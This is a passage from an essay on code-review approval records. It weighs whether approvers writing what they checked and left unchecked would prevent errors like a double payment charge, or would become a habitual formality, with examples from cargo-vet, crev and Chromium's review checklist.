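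The record might have prevented the double charge. The lead knows how the payment service behaves, so she would probably have hesitated to approve a payment change after writing that she couldn't explain its keys. If she had approved it anyway, the engineer investigating the complaint would have known where to start.

Approvers are likely to admit what they didn't check only if the admission doesn't count against them. If the shop blames the lead for the line about lost confirmations, its next approvers will leave that line out. Bodkin and colleagues' ban on punishing individuals would be just as useful here.

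### Would people fill in the form by habit?

If an approval form asked reviewers to record what they checked, they would probably fill it in out of habit, at least for routine changes. According to Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, cargo-vet displays the audit criteria and asks the auditor to type "yes" to certify having applied them. Someone who has done this fifty times may no longer read the criteria. Developers can also exempt a package instead of auditing it, which Mozilla warns often undermines the tool. crev's code includes a ready-made positive review with thoroughness set to low and understanding set to medium. If a form starts with those values, a reader can't tell whether the reviewer chose them or left them unchanged.

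An agent can also fill in the form. It could write a plausible list of unchecked cases in seconds, which the approver could submit without reading.

Detailed records also take time. If a team merges 1,000 changes a month and each record takes three minutes, its reviewers spend 50 hours on records. Chromium deliberately keeps one of its reviews light. Its *Review Checklist for //third_party/rust* calls for an owner to look at every unsafe block in a new package, but it doesn't call for a written explanation of why each block is safe, or for more than a minute or two on each.

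Even so, a specific statement has an advantage over "LGTM" because someone can show that it is false. If the lead writes that she can explain how each attempt gets its key, a colleague can ask her to do so. Occasional questions like this would make careless records riskier to write. If nobody ever checks the records, writing them will probably become a formality.

A short form also leaves less to fill in by habit. For a change to a help page, "I agree with the wording and didn't read the code" is enough. For payment code, the approver could write two sentences, one on how the change could fail and one on what she didn't check. If the same two sentences appear on twenty changes in a row, she has probably stopped thinking about her answers.
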